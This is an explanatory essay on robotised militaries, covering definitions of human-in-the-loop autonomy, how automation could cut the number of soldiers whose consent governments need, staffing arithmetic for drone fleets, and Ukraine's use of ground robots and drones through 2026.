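# Robotised militaries: how automation and cyber offence could reduce states' dependence on soldiers, and what that does to civilian control of force

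## What a robotised military is and why armies have needed people

A robotised military is an armed force in which machines, controlled by people or software, do most of the work that used to require soldiers in the field. The machines can be flying drones, boats, or uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), which are wheeled or tracked robots for supply, evacuation, mine-laying or combat. Software can also do some soldiers' work without a vehicle, such as sorting intelligence reports, drafting a staff plan or breaking into an opponent's computers. No state has a fully robotised force in 2026, though many have given particular jobs to machines.

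Robotised militaries are a political subject as much as an engineering one, because governments have always depended on people for force. A state needs people in order to fight, and its ruler depends on those people to obey.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes both dependencies as part of a wider argument about how AI could wear down human influence over institutions. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, which gave them reasons to educate those citizens and give them political rights. Governments also need their forces to obey. A government cannot antagonise its army, police and intelligence services too far, or do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies their recruits, because those forces can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. A unit or a single soldier can also refuse a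 particular order, and even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its security services.

The need for soldiers limits governments only loosely. Kulveit and colleagues grant that states have done abhorrent things while relying on people at every level, and the armies behind the worst massacres in history were made up of people. They claim only that human staffing left people some influence, and that regimes that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. This is an interpretation of history, and the strength of the effect is open to dispute.

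The need for numbers and the need for obedience can also come apart. An army of a million conscripts on the edge of mutiny has the numbers and little else. A loyal guard of five hundred obeys, and cannot hold a border. Machines may likewise relieve a government of one need and leave the other in place. If every drone has its own pilot, a drone fleet may stand in for a larger body of infantry, yet a person who can refuse still sits at each set of controls. If one officer can launch a thousand drones with a single command, the fleet may go on needing a great many mechanics and armourers, but the order to attack no longer passes through many hands. (The mechanics can still down tools. That stops a fleet too, only more slowly.)

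### The work people do in a force

Besides fighting, people in an army drive, supply, repair, gather intelligence, plan, command and break into networks. Those who repair, supply, transport and command a force without fighting themselves are its support tail, and they make up a large share of any modern army.

An army can automate each of these jobs separately, so any assessment of how robotised it is has to go job by job. A headquarters may use software to identify vehicles in aerial photographs while still relying on people to refit the tracks on its own vehicles. A cyber unit, which breaks into, disrupts or takes over an opponent's computers, does almost no physical work, so its staffing could change without the army adding any robots.

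Armies have long replaced people with machines. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) treats a military much as an economist treats a factory: it combines labour and capital to produce security, and technology determines the cheapest mix. Armour, artillery and air power all substitute capital for labour. Tanks can replace soldiers, but tanks without infantry do worse than a mixture of the two, and Gartzke expects robots to bring similar trade-offs.

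He also warns against assuming that machines take over the least skilled work first. In civilian industry, robots took repetitive jobs that require precision, while people kept many unskilled jobs because their labour was cheaper than the equipment. That judgement was based on 2019 prices, which can change, but the same reasoning applies to armies. Soldiers may keep a dull, dangerous and simple job if a machine costs too much or breaks too often.

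On Gartzke's account, the need for human judgement long held the substitution back. Combat involves an enormous number of decisions, and only people could make them, so people had to be where the decisions arose. A tank lets fewer soldiers deliver more firepower, but its crew still rides inside. Remote control loosens that constraint by letting people make the decisions from somewhere else. The idea is not new, though it now applies to many more jobs. In the Second World War, the German army used the Goliath, a small tracked carrier that an operator drove by remote control towards a tank or bunker before setting off its explosive charge.

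### One supply robot, steered and then left alone

Three terms describe how people and machines share the work. A tracked robot that carries water and ammunition from a depot to a forward position five kilometres away can illustrate all three.

At first, a soldier operates the machine remotely, watching its camera feed and deciding every turn and stop with a joystick. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) similarly defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it.

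Next, the soldier marks a line of points on a map and the robot drives from one to the next. If a fallen tree blocks the track, the robot stops and the soldier takes over. This is automation, because the machine carries out steps that people fixed in advance.

Later still, he enters only the destination. The robot's software compares possible routes, picks one, steers round the tree and switches to another road if the first has flooded. This is autonomy, which means that a machine carries out a task without a person deciding each step.

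The line between automation and autonomy is blurry, and writers draw it in different places. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins by defining autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. By this definition, even the robot following marked points has a little autonomy, since it steers itself. The paper also describes a stricter usage, in which a machine is "autonomous" only if nobody could directly predict its behaviour by inspecting the code. Under that usage, a self-driving car would be merely automated.

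They separate three things that people often confuse: how the machine relates to its human controller, how complex it is, and what kind of decision it takes over. A toaster and a land mine are both simple, and both run without a person once someone has set them. Nobody would regulate them alike, because the decisions they take over are so different. The useful question about any machine is therefore which task it performs on its own. The supply robot that picks its own route does not choose its destination or cargo, or decide whether the trip is worth making.

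The different arrangements also need different numbers of people. Suppose ten trucks with ten drivers make the trip at the same time each night. Ten remotely steered robots would need ten operators, so the army would move ten people out of reach of enemy artillery but free none of them for other work. If the robots follow routes by themselves and one soldier can supervise five, the army needs only two operators and frees eight people. The saving comes from raising the number of machines per operator, meaning how many one person can direct at the same time. Every arrangement still needs loaders and mechanics, perhaps more than before, because a robot that throws a track has no driver aboard to put it back.

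### In, on and out of the decision loop

Military writers describe a person's role in a machine's decisions in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. CNAS (2015), in a presentation to a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, gave the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but the person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person cannot intervene. At a fork, the supply robot would stop and ask in the first case, take the left-hand track while its operator stood ready to stop it in the second, and take that track after jamming had cut the radio link in the third.

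For weapons, the most important decision is the choice of target. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, explains that a fighter pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft on radar and fires a homing missile is in the loop for that choice, even if the pilot cannot call the missile back. The American Patriot air-defence system has a wartime mode in which it fires at incoming threats without waiting for approval, while its crew watches and can shut it down. The Israeli Harpy flies over a wide area in search of enemy radars and dives into one that no person selected. Scharre cautions that a crew supervising from on the loop may learn that its system is malfunctioning only after the system has hit something it should not have.

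The American directive also classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person on the loop can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

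The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities. It therefore excludes the supply robot, whether a person steers it or it finds its own way, and a program that attacks computer networks with no one directing it. An army could automate its transport, repair shops, intelligence analysis and network attacks without owning any autonomous weapons as the directive defines them. The long public argument about such weapons concerns who or what decides to kill, but unarmed machines matter just as much as armed ones to the wider question of how many willing people a government needs.

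Whether a person is in the loop depends on orders as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop, who can interrupt a mission the drone could complete by itself. Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts a person in the loop. If a machine can already act alone, a government can remove the person by changing a procedure, without buying new hardware, and outsiders may see little sign of the change.

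American rules leave some room for such a change. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The US directive sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine's chapter concerns the future, while the official was describing current practice, which is easier to change than law.

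### Keeping the armed from ruling the rest

The civil-military problem is that every society with an army arms some of its members and must then keep them from ruling it. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* explains that in a democracy, the public delegates the authority to govern to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. This gives the military the means to overthrow the government.

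According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S. Civil-Military Relations After 9/11* (2011), a strong military is at least a potential threat to the regime, but a weak one endangers the regime by failing to protect it. Scholars of autocracy call the ruler's version of this paradox the guardianship dilemma. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) describes the field's central concern as how to have a force strong enough to protect society, but also obedient enough and properly sized, so that it poses no threat itself. When soldiers did the work, an army's size in soldiers gave a rough idea of what it could do to its own country. That count would be a poor guide to a force with few soldiers and many machines.

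The civil-military balance is the distribution of power among political leaders, the armed forces and citizens. It fails most abruptly in a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by part of the elite. In the *Codebook* for their dataset of coups since 1950, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt more narrowly as an overt, unconstitutional attempt by soldiers or other insiders of the state to remove its sitting head. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

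In a self-coup, the person who seizes power already heads the government or the state, as when a president closes parliament by force and rules by decree. Powell and Thyne's coup totals exclude self-coups, which fall outside their definition because nobody removes the executive. Both coups and self-coups have needed people with guns. Coup plotters must find units that will march on the palace, and a president who closes parliament needs someone to turn the deputies away.

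Coup-proofing refers to the measures rulers take to make it harder for their own forces to overthrow them. A ruler may split the army into rival services that watch each other, give commands to relatives, or rotate generals before any of them builds a following. These are all ways of managing people, and they can leave an army worse at fighting foreign enemies. A major question about automation is how far they would still work, or be needed, in a force with few people to manage.

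### Safer soldiers and fewer soldiers

In 2026 people remotely steer most military robots, including many of the ground robots that carry supplies in Ukraine, and nothing here assumes that armies of independent robots already exist. Any exact share of remotely steered robots would be a guess, because public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an individual attack, as the Turkish news outlet Anews notes in its account of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Contractors add to the uncertainty by describing their products in whatever terms win contracts, Just Security observes.

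Soldiers who are moved out of danger are still part of the force. A drone pilot in a cellar well behind the front still needs training, pay and a reason to serve, and can still refuse to fire. Gartzke argues that remotely piloted aircraft let people inflict harm with little prospect of suffering it, which he expects to make governments more willing to use force. That would be a serious change in how wars begin, but it could happen without an army becoming any smaller. Gartzke also concedes that war without human combatants has never occurred, so claims about a fully robotised force have to rest on analogy and on what partial replacement has shown so far.

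## Stages from crewed forces to automated ones

An army can replace some of its people and keep the rest for decades, so this section divides the change into six stages: crewed equipment with machine aids; remote operation; automated tasks; one person supervising many machines; units that plan and fight under a mission order; and automated repair, supply and production. This ordering is new, and no defence ministry uses it. Official scales tend to grade a single machine. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for members of Parliament from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, describes the British Ministry of Defence's five levels, which run from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". The six stages here are based on the people a whole force still needs. Armies automate job by job, so one force can be at several stages at once.

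### The six stages

The first stage is crewed equipment with machine aids. An automatic loader reduces a tank's crew from four to three, and a computer does some of the gunner's calculations, but people still do the other jobs. Removing the crew requires a radio or satellite link that sends pictures to a remote operator and commands back to the vehicle quickly enough for the operator to drive it.

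Remote operation removes the crew from the vehicle, so the force also needs fewer people to rescue downed crews. American forces lost two MC-130 aircraft while rescuing two downed F-15 pilots in April 2026, according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Each remote machine still needs at least one operator, and it depends on its communications link. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) conceded that no link works all the time and that an enemy could jam the weak satellite signal aircraft use to determine their position. It called for keeping crewed aircraft as a hedge. A remote machine that has to survive a broken link must be able to do some things by itself.

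At the stage of automated tasks, the machine usually takes over a chore, such as taking off, landing or crossing empty sky. The force can drop the people who did only those chores, but it still needs operators for everything else. This can save a meaningful number of pilots. In *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a briefing on the same plan, Deptula (2009) counted seven aircraft in constant transit for every fifty Reapers (large armed drones) on patrol. Flying them back and forth took 70 of the 570 pilots. Before one person can control several machines, the operator must trust each machine enough to look away from it, and the control station must be able to handle more than one, which is awkward when every manufacturer has its own closed system.

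When one person supervises many machines, the force can shed most of its operators, but it keeps the supervisors, the analysts who study what the machines send back, and the support staff. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of machines one person can manage, which researchers call "fan-out", varies too much with the task, the controls and the machines' behaviour for any universal limit to make sense. In a British trial in 2020, one operator controlled a swarm of 20 drones. IEEE Spectrum reported that in a study funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, single operators managed more than 100 air and ground robots and were overloaded only 3 percent of the time in one demanding multi-day exercise.

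Averages of this kind may overstate what an operator can do. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished, and asked for its colour. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but people did worse after an increase of eight or more. The task was very different from soldiering, and the researchers point out that software can do most monitoring, which leaves the person to assign tasks and deal with surprises. But surprises are common in war, and somebody who can supervise twenty drones through a quiet hour may fail when all twenty need a decision in the same minute. A force that staffs for quiet hours will therefore be short of people when it needs them most.

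A mission order gives a purpose and some limits but leaves the method open, as in "Hold this crossing until dawn, and fire on nothing west of the road". If a unit of machines can work from an order like that, the force no longer needs most of its supervisors, or much of the headquarters staff who turn a commander's intention into timetables. It still needs the commander, people to check the limits, and everyone who supplies and maintains the machines, which stop when their batteries run flat. Exercises have come closer to this than wars have. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes four years of swarm tests at urban training ranges for a DARPA programme. It reports that by the later trials the team could consistently field large swarms on mission-level objectives, and that one of those trials examined whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. War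 is harder than a training range, because the machines have to behave as expected without supervision when the radio is silent, while an enemy tries to create conditions that nobody expected.

Automating repair, supply and production would remove the mechanics, loaders, drivers and factory workers, leaving designers, programmers and whoever decides what to build and how to use it. This last stage may be harder to reach than all the earlier ones, because an autopilot deals with a fairly narrow range of conditions, while a mechanic has to fix one vehicle that hit a tree, another that sank in a canal, and a third with an intermittent fault.

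### Two published sequences

The Air Force's 2009 plan set dates for similar steps. It began with automatic take-off and landing, and control of several aircraft by one pilot. Standard interfaces between aircraft, payloads and control stations were to follow by 2015, then full access to civil airspace by 2025. Between 2025 and 2047 the planners expected swarms, automatic attack on targets (if law and policy allowed it) and machines that do routine ground maintenance unaided.

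The planners put fighting under loose direction and automated maintenance in the same period. Treating them as separate stages allows for a force that can fight by itself but still needs people to maintain it, which seems likely to exist for some years. The plan also shows that forecast dates can be unreliable. It called for improved control of several aircraft by one pilot before the end of the 2010 fiscal year. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the plan, and The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024) still reported as news that one crew had controlled three Reapers at once.

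Sources conflict on when the Air Force first operated several remote aircraft from a single point of control. An official photograph caption from Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC) describes a December 2023 flight as the first attempt, but the 2009 planners wrote of thousands of combat hours already flown that way. The caption may refer only to the command's new control system. Either way, the practice had not become normal. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls one aircraft per crew the historical standard. Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico describes the current programme in five phases, and the first is to replace the old control station, so the Air Force evidently lacked more than software that could fly the aircraft.

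Davidson and MacAskill, researchers at the research organisation Forethought, discuss a different sequence for industrial automation in *When will AI transform the physical world?* AI first directs human workers, then autonomous replicators (robots and factories that make more of themselves) take over the physical work, and finally machines manufacture goods with atomic precision. The last phase has no counterpart among the military stages, and the second corresponds roughly to automated repair, supply and production. The first is the most interesting for armies, because software directs the work while people still carry it out. A depot could work this way long before it had robot mechanics, with a program diagnosing the fault, ordering the part and showing a lightly trained recruit which bolt to turn. The force would then need as many people as before, but they would need less skill and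 be easier to replace. Forethought's sequence is a forecast about a whole economy, and no evidence yet confirms its later phases.

### A staffing formula

A short formula shows where the people in a robotised force end up:

H = N(h/s + m + l)

H is the total staff and N is the number of machines in use. The operators work in h shifts, and each controls s machines at a time, so each machine needs h/s operators. It also needs m maintainers and l supply and command staff.

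A hypothetical fleet of 100 machines has three shifts of operators, plus one maintainer and one supply or command post for every two machines. These figures are illustrative.

| Case | Operators | Support tail | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine per operator | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 machines per operator | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| 100 machines per operator | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| 10 machines per operator, m and l halved | 30 | 50 | 80 |

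Going from one machine per operator to ten saves 270 people. Going from ten to a hundred is probably much harder to engineer and saves only 27. Halving the support tail saves 50, more than removing all thirty operators who remain at ten machines each. In general, the tail outnumbers the operators once s exceeds h/(m + l), which with these figures happens beyond three machines per operator.

The formula holds m and l fixed as s rises, but they may change. Machines that work with less supervision carry more sensors and computers, which somebody has to maintain. An extra 0.3 of a maintainer per machine would add 30 people to the fleet's staff and cancel the whole gain from raising s from ten to a hundred.

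Drone units have needed many people to operate and support their aircraft. A combat air patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock, took about 170 people when flown with Reapers or Predators, an older armed drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. A patrol by the Global Hawk, a high-flying reconnaissance drone, took about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts. Air Force Reserve Command counted more than 30 career fields supporting the Predator and Reaper patrols, including weather forecasting.

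Deptula's briefing showed the number of pilots needed for fifty Reaper patrols falling from 570 to 250 once each pilot could fly several aircraft, and to 150 at an unspecified date when half the patrols ran automatically. The slide gives the final saving as 64 percent, but its totals make it 74. Fifty patrols at 170 people each require 8,500 people, so losing 420 pilots would cut the total by about 5 percent. The two counts come from different documents and may not match exactly, but no plausible correction would raise that 5 percent to 74. The 2009 plan also kept a sensor operator for each aircraft's cameras, so with one pilot flying up to four aircraft, a crew of eight would have shrunk only to five.

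### Why robots need technicians

Layton argues in *Our New Model Robot Armies* that armies will come to resemble air forces, with a few people directing many machines and many skilled technicians maintaining them. Since technicians take years to train, recruitment has to change well before the robots arrive. He also quotes Major General Mick Ryan's forecast that by 2030 a battlegroup of 1,200 soldiers could shrink to between 250 and 300, with several thousand robots.

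Those two claims are hard to reconcile. If "several thousand" means 3,000, Ryan's battlegroup has one person for every ten robots, who has to cover operating, repair, supply and command. At half a maintainer per robot, as in the example above, the repair staff alone would number 1,500. The forecast can still come true if most of the robots are simple or disposable, or if the mechanics work in a rear depot and are counted as part of another unit.

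Disposable machines are the best reason to doubt that the tail must stay long. Nobody repairs a drone that explodes on its target, so m can fall close to zero. But a force that uses up thousands of drones a month needs many people to build, deliver and arm the replacements, although many of them will be civilians in factories. Soldiers also have a tail, because they need food, housing and doctors, and each one who leaves the front reduces that demand. Layton's argument is therefore stronger about what kind of people an army will need than about how many. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reaches a similar view, expecting fewer staff in dangerous or repetitive tasks and perhaps more demand for developers and operators with technical knowledge. The Ministry of Defence may have to pay them more to compete with industry, a difference it calls the "AI pay premium".

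### Does computer work go first?

Many people expect, with good reason, that automation will reach computer work first, then the air and the sea, and ground combat last. Software that analyses images needs no vehicle, and once it works an army can quickly copy it to every headquarters. Breaking into networks is also done on computers. A Global Hawk patrol had 160 imagery analysts, far more than its pilots, so automating analysis could replace more people than automating flight. In 2009 the Air Force already wanted its laboratories to automate such work, because most of the video it collected was not properly analysed. It is now seeking a new system with more AI tools for the planners in its air operations centres, C4ISRNET reports, though it has given no date for buying one.

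The physical environment helps explain the rest of the order. The sky is mostly empty, and in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) found thousands of uncrewed aircraft in American service when small ground robots, though popular with troops, were not yet standard equipment. They listed varied terrain, weather and changing seasons among the technical obstacles on the ground. They also blamed procurement, because the Army bought robots using methods designed for tanks and planes. Progress at sea was mixed, because harbours, rivers and deep ocean make different demands and old ships are expensive to refit.

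Historically, however, automation has not followed this order. Uncrewed aircraft took pilots out of the cockpit while rooms full of analysts went on studying images, and the success of the aircraft created more of that desk work. Air-defence systems that fire automatically at incoming missiles have been in service for more than twenty years. On the ground, bomb-disposal robots were saving lives in Iraq and Afghanistan long before any program could draft a usable staff plan. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Mingus, a retired vice chief of staff of the US Army, and Harris describe how Russian soldiers near Kharkiv surrendered to Ukrainian machines with no infantry present. Desk work also varies in how easily it can be automated, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology puts high-level strategy among the tasks less open to automation.

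Danger explains much of this. Armies first sent machines where people were dying or where an aircraft had to stay up longer than a pilot could, and accepted that a human still had to control them remotely. The expected order is more plausible for removing that remote operator than for taking the crew out of the vehicle. Even then, it fits individual tasks better than whole armed services. A robot may cross a minefield by itself years before any program can judge whether a crowd at a checkpoint is about to turn violent.

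### Exposure, headcount and consent

Progress towards a robotised force can mean that fewer people face danger, that the force employs fewer people, or that fewer people must consent to an order before it takes effect.

In the US Air Force, remote operation reduced the danger to crews but increased the number of people needed. Drone crews worked out of the enemy's reach, but commanders wanted more patrols, and the number of continuous Predator and Reaper patrols rose from 5 in 2004 to 38 in 2009. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Air Force had more than quadrupled its requirement for drone pilots since 2008. Before the Predator retired in 2018, its pilots and the Reaper's together outnumbered those in any category of crewed aircraft, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). In the formula, h/s hardly changed while N rose sharply. Automation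 can also cut headcount without making anyone safer, as when software replaces imagery analysts, who were never near the front.

Safety did not make the pilots indifferent to their work either. Air Force Times (2020) reported that Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's combat aircraft, expected to have to replace 30 percent of its drone pilots every year. Pilots who leave are not refusing orders, but the government still loses people it needs.

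The number of people who must consent to an attack can fall much faster than total staff. In the 100-machine example, an attack by the whole fleet requires 100 willing operators if each controls one machine, but only one if a single operator controls all 100. The number of people able to stop an attack from the controls therefore drops by 99 percent. Total staff fall by only about three quarters, from 400 to 103, so an observer counting salaries would underestimate how much of this check had been lost.

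The number also depends on how long the operation lasts, since a fleet can keep running for a while after its mechanics stop work. A government that can replace them quickly, or has stockpiled enough machines, may not need their consent. Rules also change the number. If each launch requires approval from two officers instead of one, an order needs one more willing person.

Official headcounts are a poor guide to how much a military depends on people, partly because they can leave out contractors. In 2009 contractors did three quarters of Air Combat Command's flight-line maintenance on Predator and Reaper drones, and all of it for the special operations command. The Air Force's planners noted that contractors do not count towards the service's official strength. A government could therefore report a much smaller force while depending on just as many people, some of them civilians with the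 right to resign.

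## Ground robots and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of how much of an army's work machines can take over. The Ukrainian army relies on aerial drones for much of its firepower and, since 2025, has used ground robots for a growing share of its front-line supply. Most of the figures come from the government or from units that want more robots, and outsiders can check few of them.

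Aerial drones came before ground robots. Bidochko's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (2026) reports that Ukrainian production of FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, rose from several thousand in 2022 to a projected five million in 2026. These drones spread in 2023, when artillery ammunition was scarce. By April 2026 officials credited uncrewed systems with destroying more than 80 percent of enemy targets (Newsmax, *Zelenskyy*, 2026). More recently, the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch that Ukraine set up in 2024 for drones and robots, said they killed or wounded 20,025 Russian soldiers in November, or 29 percent of the Russian losses Ukraine claimed for that month (UA.News, *New Record*, 2026).

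### Why robots took over the supply run

Cheap drones have made it dangerous to move anything near the front. Reconnaissance drones watch the roads and tree lines, and when they spot a pickup truck or a medic crossing a field, an attack can follow within minutes. Soldiers call this area the kill zone. Robert Brovdi, commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, said it reached 20 kilometres from the front line, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s expanding robot army can help address manpower shortages*. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, adds that drones steered through fibre-optic cable have extended it deep into the Ukrainian rear.

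Drones broke the usual way of supplying a front, which Bidochko (2026) describes in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. Large trucks unload well to the rear. Pickups and then quad bikes or motorcycles take the goods further, and soldiers carry them the last stretch on foot. Each transfer cuts the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Drones also force units to scatter and dig in, so they need more batteries, jammers and building materials, which are harder to deliver. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. UNITED24 Media notes that in some sectors getting to the front can be more dangerous than holding a position there.

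Ground robots carry supplies to front-line positions from the last place a truck can reach at tolerable risk. Heavy aerial drones do the same job, and bring some of the most forward positions almost all their food, water and ammunition.

A shortage of soldiers made the change more urgent. Military Times' *‘We don’t have infantry’* (February 2026) reported that front-line units often had 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers held five to ten kilometres of front. About 200,000 troops were absent without leave. Analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000.

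### What the mission count measures

The main record of robot missions is in DELTA, the software Ukrainian units use to share battlefield information and plan operations. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives the monthly totals up to August, and The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the October total.

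| 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 7,511 | 7,960 | 9,072 | 11,028 | 14,059 | 16,664 | 19,940 | 25,143 | 31,398 |

October's figure is more than four times January's and comes to about a thousand missions a day. But growth slowed from 51 percent between June and August to 25 percent between August and October.

The missions are supply and evacuation runs. A unit plans each run in DELTA, which writes a report and awards points once the result is verified, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*. The Kyiv Independent explains that DELTA logs each successful mission, so the series leaves out failed runs, such as those in which the robot hits a mine on the way out.

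Units can spend their points on drones, robots and jammers in Brave1 Market, a government-run online marketplace. Evacuating one wounded person earns 70 to 120 points. Janes lists 12 points for inflicting a casualty and 40 for destroying a tank, so one evacuation can earn as much as destroying three tanks.

These rewards give units a reason to record missions that they would once have made without paperwork. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* reports that the number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. Dividing the monthly totals by those numbers gives about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, which would mean that all of the growth up to May came from more units reporting. Bidochko gives the same two numbers for units *employing* robots, in which case the growth would be real. If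 Ukrinform's wording is accurate, some of the added units may already have had robots and started reporting their missions once doing so earned rewards.

Points could also change how units make deliveries. If a supply run earns the same whatever it carries, a unit gains by splitting one load between two trips. Verification makes it harder to invent missions but would not prevent units from splitting loads.

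Even so, procurement figures suggest that much of the growth is real. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) reports that Ukraine had contracted more than 22,000 robots in 2026 by late August, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. That was fewer than the 25,000 that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, had said Ukraine was contracting in the first half of the year alone (UATV, 2026). A contracted robot may also take months to reach a unit. But Ukraine had no makers of ground robots before the full-scale invasion and now has more than 200, so the supply has grown.

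### Losses, costs and crews

Even the units with the most ground robots use them mainly for transport. Bidochko found that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots carry out up to 90 percent of deliveries.

Such figures do not describe the whole army. The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but they account for at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations across the front, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Most wounded soldiers still leave on foot or in crewed vehicles. Small Wars Journal puts the robots' share of all front-line logistics at roughly 80 percent. That figure is hard to reconcile with the uneven spread of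 robots between units and may reflect the best-equipped sectors.

The army loses many of these machines. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade reported losing two to five a day. An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions four out of five robots fail to arrive. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed before a seventh completed the 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. She points out that losing six robots to save one soldier looks disastrous if one counts equipment, but reasonable compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground.

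Other figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per delivery, which Bidochko does not give. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 300 tons by robot in January 2026, up from 30 tons a year earlier. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives loads of 200 to 300 kilograms, which implies about 1,200 deliveries. If the brigade lost two to five robots a day, and each cost $10,000 to $30,000, the range Small Wars Journal gives for an armed one, it would lose one robot for every 8 to 20 deliveries, at a cost of roughly $500 to $3,750 per delivery. These inputs come from different units and dates, and the estimate leaves out wages, repairs and the cargo.

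Staffing the robots is the other large burden. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the kill zone, and the robots rarely exceed 15 kilometres an hour, so one trip can take hours of uninterrupted steering. An evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 took 12 hours to cover about 12 kilometres each way. The Lowy Institute observed in an earlier article on Ukraine's drone defences that each mission typically also needs a team of soldiers to supervise and support it.

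The fleet may still need relatively few operators. If each of October's thousand daily missions covered 30 to 40 kilometres there and back at top speed, they would require roughly 300 operators working eight-hour shifts. If every mission took 12 hours, they would require about 1,500. Neither figure includes failed runs, loaders or mechanics, but both are far below a shortfall of 300,000. The labour needed for training, repair and maintaining communications links is more likely to limit the fleet.

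### A position held and a position taken

Combat missions are rare, but they bear most directly on whether a government can fight without infantry. In late 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps said a ground robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Kirichenko reports that soldiers steered it remotely and serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. Mykola Zinkevych of the corps said only the robot was at the position.

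If the claim is accurate, this is a considerable achievement, because infantry would have had to live there for six weeks while others risked their lives to feed, relieve and evacuate them. But the claim comes from the unit that carried out the operation, and the length of the stay does not show how hard Russian troops tried to take the position. A machine gun can stop people crossing open ground, but it cannot search a cellar. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, RUSI land warfare expert Robert Tollast expects ground drones to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry.

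The robot needed servicing about 22 times in 45 days. If it drove back each time, the position was left empty for a while, and if the crew went forward, people still had to cross the kill zone. The robot probably replaced the soldiers who would have sat in the trench, but other people were still needed to keep the trench defended.

President Volodymyr Zelensky made the second claim in April 2026. He said that ground robots and drones alone, without infantry, had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered and Ukraine had suffered no losses. Newsmax notes that officials did not disclose the location and that nobody could verify the claim independently. Experts told The Moscow Times that the statement was mainly a public relations move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

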